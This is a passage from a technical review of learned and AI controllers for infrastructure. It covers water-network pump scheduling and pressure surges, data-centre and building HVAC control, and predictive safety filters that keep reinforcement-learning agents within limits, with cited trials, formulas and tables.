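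Besner and colleagues acknowledge that the lower wave speed is a crude stand-in for energy losses that the model leaves out. They adjusted the model to match falling pressure after pump failures, so an agent should be wary of reusing it for a different action. If a valve closure suddenly stopped the flow, the halved speed would also halve the predicted pressure rise, from 108 m to 54 m in cast iron, and the tests don't show that the lower figure would be right.

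Neural networks might speed up transient calculations. *A Knowledge-Inspired Hierarchical Physics-Informed Neural Network for Pipeline Hydraulic Transient Simulation* (2024) tested several on changes in throughput in a long pipeline. An ordinary neural network's predictions differed clearly from the observed pressures and flows. The best design, whose training included the governing equations, was about as accurate as commercial software. However, the test pipeline had none of the branches and loops that split and reflect waves in a city's water network.

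### Learned control of pumps

Recent experiments in water control mostly concern slower decisions, such as when to fill tanks. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) used a model of Randers, a Danish town of about 64,000 people. Its network has 4,549 nodes and eight pumping stations. The controller ran two of these stations, which supply three tanks.

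The researchers ran an EPANET model with many starting tank levels and pump flows, then fitted a linear surrogate that predicts tank levels from current levels, pump flows and total demand. They recorded the surrogate's largest errors. Their MPC controller plans 24 hours ahead in hourly steps, seeking to keep the tanks within limits for any error up to that size. Each plan includes rules for adjusting later pump flows as errors appear. The researchers compared this controller with others, including ordinary MPC, which assumes no error, and MPC with a fixed safety margin on tank levels.

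Each cell below gives the average daily electricity cost and the number of tank-level violations over 100 simulated days. "Random" errors vary freely within their limits. "Opposed" errors push the two tank levels in opposite directions and are always at least half their maximum size. "Extreme" errors also push the levels in opposite directions, but at full size every hour.

| Errors in the test | Robust MPC | Ordinary MPC | MPC with fixed margin |
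|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only, random | €421, 0 | €387, 391 | €408, 0 |
| Surrogate only, extreme | €692, 0 | €768, 2,266 | €765, 2,088 |
| Surrogate and demand, random | €457, 0 | €395, 378 | €422, 0 |
| Surrogate and demand, opposed | €705, 17 | €769, 2,214 | €769, 1,769 |
| Surrogate and demand, extreme | €755, 2,068 | €765, 2,298 | €759, 2,240 |

With random errors, the fixed margin prevented every violation at a lower cost than the robust controller did. The robust controller was worth its cost when the errors were consistently in the same direction, because it moved the tank levels away from their limits early. In the last row, the pumps lacked the capacity to correct the errors, so no plan could help much. The lower limit was a half-full tank, kept as an emergency reserve, so a violation does not mean that customers ran out of water.

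These results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in Randers, because the researchers tested it on the linear surrogate itself, with errors drawn from the range the controller had allowed for. The demand errors went up to 10% of the highest expected demand. A leak within that range might look like extra demand, but the researchers did not test leaks, and a large burst would also change how the water flows. They did not check customers' pressure or compare costs with the town's present schedule, so the study gives no figure for energy saved.

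The controller can also change each pump's flow by up to 100 litres per second from one hour to the next, with no limit on how quickly the pump makes the change. In a 400 mm main, a flow of 100 litres per second moves at about 0.8 m/s. Stopping it suddenly would change the head by 81 m at a wave speed of 1,000 m/s. A plan with no violations could therefore still damage the pipe, depending on the equipment that carries it out.

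*Gym4ReaL* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on a simulated town network. The agent chooses which pumps run, aiming to meet demand without overfilling the tanks. Its results were steadier than those of the simple rules used for comparison, but the network was simulated in EPANET, which doesn't model surges, so the agent could switch pumps abruptly without causing one. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), the agent doses chlorine at five points and doesn't control the pumps. Its surrogate, trained on an EPANET-based simulator, predicts two flows and 17 chlorine readings in five-minute steps. Both experiments took place in simulation, and neither could test surges.

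Surrogates can mislead an agent even about steady flow. *Graph Neural Networks for Pressure Estimation in Water Distribution Systems* (2023) reports that its fast pressure estimates may not fully satisfy conservation of energy. *Water-network decisions share one hydraulic gradient* (2026) notes that researchers report how well surrogates predict pressure, but not how well they predict the change in pressure when a setting changes. Suppose increasing a pump's flow from 50 to 60 litres per second raises the pressure from 30 to 32 m, but a surrogate predicts a fall from 31.2 to 30.8 m. Each prediction is within 1.2 m of the true value, yet an agent trying to raise the pressure would turn the pump down. The paper offers a version of EPANET that calculates these changes exactly. It is slower than the original, but developers could use it to check a surrogate before an agent relies on it.

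### Limiting how fast pumps and valves change

An agent can avoid most surges of its own making without simulating any waves. Rearranging the formula for a gradual stop gives a limit on how fast the velocity in a pipe may change:

$$\left|\frac{dV}{dt}\right|\le\frac{g\,\Delta H_{\max}}{2L}$$

For a 2 km pipe that can safely take a 20 m change in head, the flow velocity can change by at most 0.049 m/s per second. In a 400 mm main, that is about 6 litres per second each second, so a pump would need at least 16 seconds to go from 100 litres per second to zero. This delay has almost no effect on an hourly schedule. The limit does not depend on the wave speed, which was so uncertain in the Canadian network.

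The formula describes a single pipe with one change at a time. If two valves on the same main each cause a 20 m rise at the same moment, the total is 40 m. Reopening a valve at the wrong moment can also strengthen a wave still travelling back and forth. The limit should therefore apply to the total flow in a main, and an agent should let the wave from a change die away before reversing that change. For a branching network, engineers could run a transient simulator in advance, store a safe speed and order for each common operation, and repeat the work when the network changes. The National Drinking Water Clearinghouse's *Water Hammer* fact sheet already advises surge analysis for major changes in operation.

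Utilities use such limits without any AI. *Repairing the water network*, from the Adelaide utility SA Water, says that crews shut off and refill mains gradually. Stanley Consultants (2023) listed slow-acting valves and variable-frequency drives in the initial upgrade plan for a New Orleans treatment plant where power outages and surges had caused problems. These drives let a pump change speed gradually.

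None of this helps when the power fails, because a drive needs electricity to slow a pump gently. Stored water can maintain the pressure instead. The New Orleans water utility built towers that can do this for up to 40 minutes in an outage, as part of a programme projected to cost $110 million (SWBNO, 2023).

An agent on the power grid can cause the same sudden stop by cutting electricity to a pumping station, as Denton did during the Texas freeze. If the power cut can wait half a minute, warning the water utility would give it time to slow the pumps first. A water agent also needs a fallback plan for losing its data that includes a gradual shutdown, rather than switching everything off at once.

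## Cooling and HVAC: planning with learned models of heat

A building that loses some of its cooling usually takes minutes or hours to become too warm, so an agent has time to correct a bad prediction, whereas a pressure wave can burst a water main within seconds. Learned controllers have run real cooling plants since at least 2018, while learned agents for grid switching and pump scheduling have mostly run in simulation. The better trials of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) report savings of roughly 10 to 20%. One of these trials also produced a model that predicted well, even though its predictions did not depend on the actions it was meant to compare.

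### How a chilled-water plant is coupled

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual cooling system in a large building. Air handlers blow warm indoor air across coils carrying cold water, which cools the air and condenses some of its moisture. Pumps return the warmed water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water. That loop carries the heat to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation removes it. Evaporation works less well in humid air, so the plant's efficiency depends on outdoor humidity as well as temperature.

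Suppose an agent tries to save energy by raising the chilled-water temperature from 6 to 7 °C. With invented but plausible numbers, the effects are:

1. The chiller has less work to do, so its power falls from 200 kW to about 194 kW.
2. The coils must still remove 1,000 kW of heat from the same air, which requires an average water temperature of about 9 °C. The water used to return at 12 °C, so it must now return at 11 °C.
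3. Each litre now warms by 4 °C instead of 6 °C, so the pumps must deliver 60 litres per second instead of 40.
4. Pump power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, from 10 kW to about 34 kW.

The plant as a whole uses 18 kW more, although the chiller's meter shows a saving. If the pumps can deliver only 50 litres per second, the coils cannot remove all the heat and the rooms slowly warm. Warmer coils also condense less moisture, so the air can become too humid even where the temperature stays right. A forecast limited to the chiller would leave out the extra power use, the warming and the humidity.

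Whether an action helps can also depend on the load. In mild weather at one of Luo and colleagues' sites, running two chillers instead of one used more power at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW) but less at 800 tons. Effects also arrive at different speeds. Water flow responds within about five minutes, but a chiller in that plant could not start or stop more than once every two hours.

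Rooms affect one another too. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran one quarter of the floor area. By lowering the temperature there, it saved $1.83 in that quarter. Heat then flowed in from the rest of the building, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the true saving was $0.62. If energy prices change slowly, the overestimate relative to the true saving is

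$$e=\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled zone and its neighbour, and α₁₀ how easily it passes between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In the simulated building, the ratio was 2, so the apparent saving was about three times the true one. For a room with no outside wall, the whole apparent saving is false. An agent whose reward counts only its own rooms would therefore earn credit for drawing heat from its neighbours.

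### Google's data centres, 2016 and 2018

Google began with a system that only advised its operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers used. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would stay within operating limits. In a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%.

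Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system, which runs in the cloud, takes a snapshot of the sensor readings.
2. Its networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.
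3. It discards actions with low confidence and actions that would break limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the plant moves automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return control to the ordinary rules at any time.

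The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, even though Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. This restriction reduced the savings somewhat, but it probably also kept the plant close to conditions in the training data. The 30% figure compares energy per ton of cooling before and after AI control began. Gamble and Gao do not explain how they allowed for differences in weather or equipment, so the figure is weaker evidence than a side-by-side trial would be.

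### A side-by-side trial in two commercial sites

Luo and colleagues ran such a trial with Trane, a supplier of building controls. One site was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

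The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Those rules had been freshly tuned before the trials, so the agent might save more compared with an average plant. But it saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near its capacity and the agent has little choice in how to run it. Neither trial covered a full year, so a site with long, hot summers might save less.

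Every five minutes, the agent scored up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It had to keep the settings within 59 limits, which software can guarantee. It also had to meet 24 limits on later measurements, such as the temperature of the water supply, which it could do only if its predictions were right. When no permitted action remained, or the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, control returned to the ordinary rules until an operator switched the agent back on.

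Sometimes the limits contradicted one another, leaving the agent no permitted action. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never needed to write down every limit as a formula. The researchers found several overly strict limits by noticing that the ordinary controller took actions that the agent was not allowed to take.

Faulty sensors caused a subtler problem. At times, a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F water in the pipe. This saved energy safely as long as the error lasted. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F over the limit until the agent adjusted. Luo and colleagues do not report that this happened, but they did record a large jump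 in readings after one recalibration.

The agent's learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which is not far enough to decide whether to stop a chiller that cannot restart for two hours. The team used hand-written rules to set how many chillers ran, so the savings come from both the learned predictions and the rules.

### Field trials and tests since 2025

Many published savings are hard to trust. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings and judged that 71% used methods that could give misleading results. Among 80 papers on commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of these 46 explicitly corrected the reported savings for heat from neighbouring rooms. The papers with reliable methods gave average cost savings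 of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported or discussed what the controllers cost to install and run.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) tested a reinforcement-learning (RL) controller and a model predictive control (MPC) controller in the same occupied house in Indiana, each for about a month. Both planned 24 hours ahead with the same simple thermal model. Engineers fitted the MPC controller's model beforehand and left it fixed, while the RL controller kept adjusting its own.

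| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people uncomfortable | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The difference in savings between the two controllers was not statistically significant. Much of the saving seems to have come from keeping the house cooler, especially under RL, and the occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month. The controllers also ran in different winters, 2023 and 2025. RL's clearest advantage was in labour, since the researchers estimate that setting up the control software in another house would take two days with RL and five with MPC.

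A simple simulator can train a useful controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified thermal model calibrated with measurements from a real building. In simulation, the agent held temperatures as well as an ideal MPC controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. This second test had no ideal MPC controller for comparison, so the agent may have wasted energy there too.

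*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared MPC with two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels. Each controller either weighed discomfort against energy (a "soft" limit) or treated the comfort range as a "hard" limit, which in practice meant a much larger penalty. The table gives averages over three two-week tests. One kelvin-hour of violation is an hour spent 1 °C outside the comfort range.

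| Controller | Energy, kWh per m² | Violations, kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft limit | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, soft limit | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, soft limit | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

With soft limits, the three algorithms used nearly the same amount of energy, while switching to a hard limit increased energy use by 7 to 33%. The choice of penalty therefore affected energy use more than the choice between planning and learning. When the penalty was very small, the optimal plan was not to heat the house at all. MPC had about half as many violations as the learned controllers at similar energy use, but it had better information, including exact forecasts of the heat from people and appliances. Exact weather forecasts helped every controller except the ordinary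 one, which didn't use forecasts.

### Why errors in a heat forecast usually fade

How far a long forecast drifts depends on whether its old errors fade or grow. Suppose every step adds a new error *b* and multiplies the error so far by a factor *a*:

$$e_{k+1}=a\,e_k+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k=b\,\frac{1-a^k}{1-a}\quad(a\neq1).$$

With *b* at 0.1 °C, everything depends on *a*.

| Steps ahead | Past errors shrink by 10% a step (*a* = 0.9) | Past errors persist (*a* = 1) | Past errors grow by 5% a step (*a* = 1.05) |
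|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 12 | 0.7 °C | 1.2 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 24 | 0.9 °C | 2.4 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 48 | 1.0 °C | 4.8 °C | 18.8 °C |

When *a* is below 1, as it usually is for heat, the error never exceeds *b*/(1 − *a*), which is 1 °C for the first case in the table. If a model predicts that a heated room is 1 °C warmer than it really is, it also predicts that the room will lose more heat to the walls and the outdoors, which brings the next prediction back towards the truth.

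The values that Mulayim and colleagues fitted for their MPC controller give an hourly factor for the Indiana house:

$$a=\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{6.5}\left(\frac{1}{1.06}+\frac{1}{2.04}\right)\right]\approx0.80$$

Here 6.5 is the heat in kilowatt-hours that warms the house by 1 °C, 1.06 is the resistance to heat flow into the walls and furniture, and 2.04 is the resistance to heat flow to the outdoors. Past errors shrink by about 20% an hour, so a new error of 0.1 °C every hour would never add up to more than about 0.5 °C. But the model holds the temperature of the walls and furniture constant, and a real error in that temperature would fade more slowly.

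In a longer test, Liebeskind and colleagues ran their MPC controller's thermal model for two weeks without correcting it, and its typical error was only 0.25 °C. If each of the 1,344 steps of 15 minutes had added 0.01 °C of error in the same direction, and none of it had faded, the model would have ended more than 13 °C off. They gave the model the true weather and the recorded heat-pump settings, and the house they compared it with was itself a simulation, so errors in an actual building would be larger.

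This stability helps explain why learned models have worked for cooling, so their success there is only limited evidence that they would work for power grids. Small errors can fade in a grid that is far from its limits. Near a limit, a small error can change whether the model predicts that a line will trip. If that prediction is wrong, the predicted grid and the real one have different connections, and the error no longer fades. Cooling plants have such thresholds too. A chiller can shut itself down to protect its compressor, and a model fitted to smooth temperature changes would be poor at predicting what happens next.

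Luo and colleagues used networks that predicted the next 15 minutes in one step, so errors did not accumulate from feeding predictions back in. The networks predicted the average power and the highest or lowest value of each measurement that had a limit.

### Accurate predictions that ignored the action

In the commercial trial, Luo and colleagues changed the settings fed into their model and found that its predictions often barely changed. The ordinary controller had kept many settings almost constant, so the model could predict well from the weather, the load and other measurements alone. Its average error was low, but it couldn't help choose between settings because it predicted nearly the same result for all of them.

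The team then wrote tests based on physics and past data. In one test, they changed the number of running chillers from two to one and compared the predicted change in energy with the change engineers expected. They also cut the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. These changes made the model respond to its settings, although its average error sometimes rose.

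Even so, the model did not learn how much power the condenser-water pumps used. If the rules start an extra pump only on hot days, a model trained on that data cannot separate the effect of the pump from the effect of the heat. The researchers solved this by training only on data from the agent's own operation, which included deliberate experiments. They left out the ordinary controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it. An agent on a power grid could not safely experiment as freely.

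Mulayim and colleagues similarly chose a version of their RL model with a larger temperature error, because the versions with the smallest errors seemed to greatly underestimate how much the heating would warm the house.

*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) argues more generally that realistic-looking predictions do not show that a model can support reliable interventions. The paper focuses mainly on video-generating models and on medicine, where a model might show a tumour shrinking without treatment. It proposes judging a model by whether it obeys known constraints and leads to good decisions when an agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues' survey of world models for embodied agents likewise separates "plausible" models from "controllable" ones, which also predict how an action changes the outcome. The early cooling model was plausible but not controllable,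 so the argument applies to temperature data as well as video.

A model can also be unrealistic in one respect and still help. During the month in Indiana, the RL model's estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, but the same error could have been serious in a house that needed cooling on sunny afternoons. Measuring results is the only way to tell whether such an error matters, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy with the energy it eventually saves.

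### How an optimiser finds the model's mistakes

An optimiser can choose a dangerous action even when its model is usually accurate. Suppose a data hall must stay below 27 °C, and the 1,000 cheapest candidate actions would each heat it to 28 °C. If the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, it will wrongly predict a temperature below 27 °C for about 23 of them. Those 23 look safe and cost less than any truly safe action, so the optimiser picks one of them. Searching through more candidates makes this mistake more likely.

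A common remedy is to train an ensemble and treat disagreement among its members as a warning. Luo and colleagues used ten networks and accepted an action only if

$$\mu+\alpha\,\sigma\le u,$$

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks, *u* is the limit and α sets the caution. They used α = 1 and added a similar penalty to the predicted energy use. In the data-hall example, if σ is 0.5 °C, this margin reduces the number of dangerous actions that pass from 23 to about one, but the optimiser can still choose that one. Raising α to 2 leaves only about a 3% chance that any passes. It would also reject about 84% of the actions that would hold the hall at a safe 26.5 °C.

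The spread only measures how much the networks' predictions differ, so it can be small even when all of them are wrong. Luo and colleagues' ten networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. If none of the ten had accounted for the number of pumps, their predictions could have been close together but wrong. An ensemble therefore does not replace tests like the ones that exposed this fault.

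Physical structure can rule out some shared mistakes. *ETCInfer* (2026) describes a scheduler for AI data centres that combines physical structure with an ensemble. It reports that a physics term in training keeps predictions consistent with a thermal model in unfamiliar conditions, and that the variance across the ensemble helps choose the temperature setting. The structure has to be specific, however. In the Indiana house, the RL model had the form of a thermal circuit, but nothing required its solar term to be positive.

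Short horizons give prediction errors less time to build up. Wang and colleagues cite MBPO, a learning method that limits the length of its simulated runs for this reason, and MOPO and COMBO, which learn from existing records with conservative objectives. In the chilled-water example, however, a 15-minute forecast would include the extra pump power but could miss rooms that became too warm an hour later.

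It is still unclear how much each remedy contributes in a real plant. Luo and colleagues could not test theirs separately because each comparison would have needed a long side-by-side run. A separate simulator can provide another check because it does not necessarily share the networks' mistakes. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) lists real-time evaluation of actions before they are used as one of the needs of data-centre control. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a liquid-cooling simulator that its developers validated against the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system.

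*LC-Opt* also proposes running an agent in "shadow mode" before it takes control. The agent receives live data and computes its actions, but the software only records them and compares them with the existing controller's. This can reveal missing sensors, forbidden settings and strange decisions without risk, but it can't show that the model underestimates the harm of an action, because the plant never carries the action out. That is a good reason for the plan's next step, in which the agent controls a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

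## Predictive safety filters: requiring a safe way back

The cooling agent in the commercial trial rejected actions that it expected to break a limit within 15 minutes. An action can pass this kind of check and still lead to a state from which every later action breaks a limit. A predictive safety filter is stricter, accepting an action only if some plan begins with it, respects every limit, and ends in a state that a known controller can keep safe from then on.

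Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* so that any learning algorithm could control a dangerous system. The filter doesn't need information about the agent's goal because it only has to find a safe plan, which is generally easier than finding one that achieves the goal well.

### A tank that overflows after the order to stop

Suppose the level in a tank may not exceed 10 m. Starting the pump adds 2 m in that step, and an order to stop takes effect only after two more steps, each adding another 2 m. Nothing drains the tank.

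| Level at the start | After one step, when the agent orders a stop | After two steps | After three steps | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 7 m | 9 m | 11 m | Reject |
| 4 m | 6 m | 8 m | 10 m | Accept |

A check of only the next state would accept the start at 5 m, because 7 m is well below the limit. But at 7 m, even an immediate order to stop would come too late to prevent a breach of the limit.

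The filter has to keep track of orders already given as well as the tank's level, because the level alone doesn't fully describe the state of this system. At 7 m, the tank is safe if the pump is off and certain to overflow if the pump is running.

If the pump had a variable speed, the filter could also reduce a request instead of rejecting it. At 5 m there is room for three steps of about 1.67 m, so the filter would lower a request for 2 m per step to that amount.

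### The optimisation problem

At each step *k* the agent proposes an action *u*ᴸ, and the filter solves

$$\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}}\ \lVert u^L-u_{0|k}\rVert$$

subject to, for *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1,

$$x_{0|k}=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1|k}=f(x_{i|k},u_{i|k}),$$

$$x_{i|k}\in\mathcal{X},\qquad u_{i|k}\in\mathcal{U},\qquad (x_{i|k},u_{i|k})\in\mathcal{Z},\qquad x_{N|k}\in\mathcal{S}.$$

- *x*(*k*) is the measured state, here the level and the pump's status.
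- *u*ᵢ|ₖ is the action that the plan made at step *k* intends for *i* steps later, and *x*ᵢ|ₖ is the state it predicts for that moment.
- *N* is the number of steps in the plan. The tank needs at least three.
- *f*, 𝒳 and 𝒰 are the model, the permitted states and the possible actions, as in model predictive control (MPC).
- 𝒵 contains the combinations of state and action for which the model is accurate.
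- 𝒮 is the terminal safe set, the states from which a known controller can respect all limits indefinitely. For the tank, it contains every level up to 10 m with the pump off, and the controller simply leaves the pump off.

The double bars denote the distance between the agent's proposal and the first action of the plan. If the proposal is safe, that distance is zero and the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest action from which a safe plan continues. Like MPC, it then measures the state and plans again, but its objective is only to minimize the distance from the agent's proposal.

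### Why one safe plan leads to another

The terminal safe set supplies the guarantee that basic MPC lacks, that an acceptable plan will still exist at the next step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. At step *k*, the filter has a plan of *N* actions that respects all limits and ends in 𝒮.
2. It applies the first action. If the model is exact, the system arrives at the state the plan predicted, which is within the limits.
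3. The other *N* − 1 actions still lead from there to 𝒮 without breaking a limit.
4. In 𝒮 the known controller takes over. If its next action keeps the system in 𝒮, adding that action to the end gives a full plan of *N* steps.

A safe plan at one step therefore implies a safe plan at the next, whatever the agent proposes.

Wabersich and Zeilinger require slightly less of the known controller, which may leave 𝒮 as long as it stays within the limits. There may then be no new plan of full length, so their algorithm looks for one that is a step shorter. The rest of the old plan is such a plan. If the plans keep getting shorter until no steps remain, the known controller takes over.

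The proof assumes that a safe plan exists when the filter starts. At Landesbergen in 2006, a filter switched on just before the busbar coupling could have rejected the coupling, but it could not have guaranteed that the line would stay in service, because the grid was already insecure.

### Reserving a margin for error

Because real models are never exact, robust MPC assumes a largest possible error and plans against tighter limits. If the pump may raise the level by up to 0.2 m more per step than the model predicts, the filter lowers the 10 m limit to 9.8, 9.6 and 9.4 m for the three steps of the plan. The agent can then start the pump only when the level is at 3.4 m or below.

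The proof also holds with these margins. In the worst case, a start at 3.4 m leads to 5.6 m instead of 5.4 m, and the predicted levels for the rest of the plan are then 7.6 and 9.6 m. Those levels are now one and two steps away, so their limits are 9.8 and 9.6 m, and the plan still passes.

Tube MPC surrounds the planned path with a band, or tube, that contains the real path as long as errors stay within the bound. A correcting controller can keep the tube narrow. If a small drain valve removed half of any excess at each step, the excess could reach 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 m over three steps, and the pump could start at 3.65 m. But the filter would have to reserve some of the valve's capacity for these corrections, leaving less for the agent.

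Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink each limit at step *i* by the fraction

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where ε is the margin for one step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is larger when deviations take longer to correct. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The agent learned to do this in eight attempts without breaking a limit, while the same learning method without the filter did break limits. They used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps, so the limits had shrunk by 38% at the end of the plan. With the same values, a longer plan would have no room left by its 58th step.

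Probabilistic versions replace the largest possible error with a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger require the system to respect all limits at all times with that probability, which is much stricter than requiring it at each step. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide an overall risk among the steps. A filter that acts every minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. Dividing a yearly risk of 1% equally among them leaves each decision a risk of only about one in 53 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that requires a margin of 5.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a 1% risk at a single step.

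### Trials on real equipment

Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, tested a predictive filter on a 23.2-ton construction machine. Its sensors do not report the gear or the hydraulic pressures, so they could not build an accurate physical model. A learned controller handles the engine, and the filter plans with a simple model of how the loader responds to speed and steering commands. The filter's terminal safe set contains the states from which the loader can stop before it reaches an obstacle.

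In simulation, they compared three ways of measuring how far a plan departs from what the agent wants.

| What the filter compares | Average distance from the intended position | Smallest clearance | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First command only | 1.65 m until it got stuck | 0.17 m | Never finished |
| All commands in the plan | 3.60 m | 1.59 m | 177 s |
| All commands and predicted positions | 1.49 m | 1.08 m | 137 s |

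The first version used the original cost function. At the first obstacle, its commands began to chatter, or jump back and forth. The loader hit nothing, but it never got past the obstacle. Recursive feasibility guarantees that the agent can stay within limits, but not that it will complete its task.

The researchers then ran the third version on the real machine and set the intended path close to a corridor wall. The side of the loader stayed at least about 0.5 m from the walls. They had earlier driven the loader without the filter on other paths but report no unfiltered run in the corridors, so the trial is better evidence that the filter can work in real time than of how many collisions it prevents.

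Chattering often starts because the agent learned its task without the filter and keeps proposing actions that the filter has to correct. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) addresses this by training the agent with the filter in place and penalising it for each correction. In experiments with a small drone, this training eliminated violations, provided that each run began from a state with a safe plan, which the filter can check beforehand. It also made the real drone fly more smoothly and follow its path better.

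Researchers have also tested other kinds of filter against people trying to defeat them. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a corridor on a closed track. The filter uses reachability, which calculates the states from which the car can still stay in the corridor. It kept the car inside, often by steering in the opposite direction to the driver.

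In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator guided a robot to one electrical switch and then deliberately towards the wrong one. The robot never operated the wrong switch in 12 attempts. The filter changed 8.45% of the commands in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in the other, and took at most 22.2 milliseconds. But it checks only the robot's movements, so it would not have stopped a robot from coupling the busbars at Landesbergen if the robot had used the switch it was meant to operate.

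Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, used a safety filter on a laboratory network with pumps and a raised tank. The filter predicts the tank level one step ahead and corrects the pump if the level might leave its range. It also learns its model's errors as it runs. For about the first three hours, its predictions were so uncertain that it intervened often, and the agent's policy took about eight hours to settle. Later the level stayed within its limits. Ledesma acknowledges that one step is enough only because the pump can correct the level in that time. With the delayed stop in the tank example, this filter would accept the start at 5 m.

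### Simulated energy systems

For buildings and power grids, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) models an apartment using measurements from an occupied research building. When the grid operator asks the building to limit its energy use for some hours, a filter divides the remaining allowance by the remaining time and adjusts the heating accordingly. The building met every request and used up to 50% less energy than with a rule-based controller, but spent slightly more time outside the comfort range. The filter needs no thermal model because switching the heating off always respects a cap on energy, whereas guaranteeing a room temperature would be much harder.

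The nearest safe action can also be a poor one. In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) simulated a site with several linked energy sources and stores. Early in training, an agent whose filter always chose the nearest safe action achieved 86.1% of an unfiltered agent's performance. Switching to a simple hand-written policy for large corrections raised this to 92.4%. After training, a version that also improved its constraints from data reached 104.9%, so safety need not reduce performance in the long run.

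*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) checks a learned frequency controller in two stages on a simulated 140-bus grid. The first stage screens line flows in under 10 milliseconds, and the second uses a simplified dynamic model to test whether the frequency remains stable. The dynamic model covers some of what a steady-state power flow calculation leaves out. A model that lumps the generators together would still generally miss oscillations between regions, like those before the Spanish blackout.

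### Four ways to overflow an approved tank

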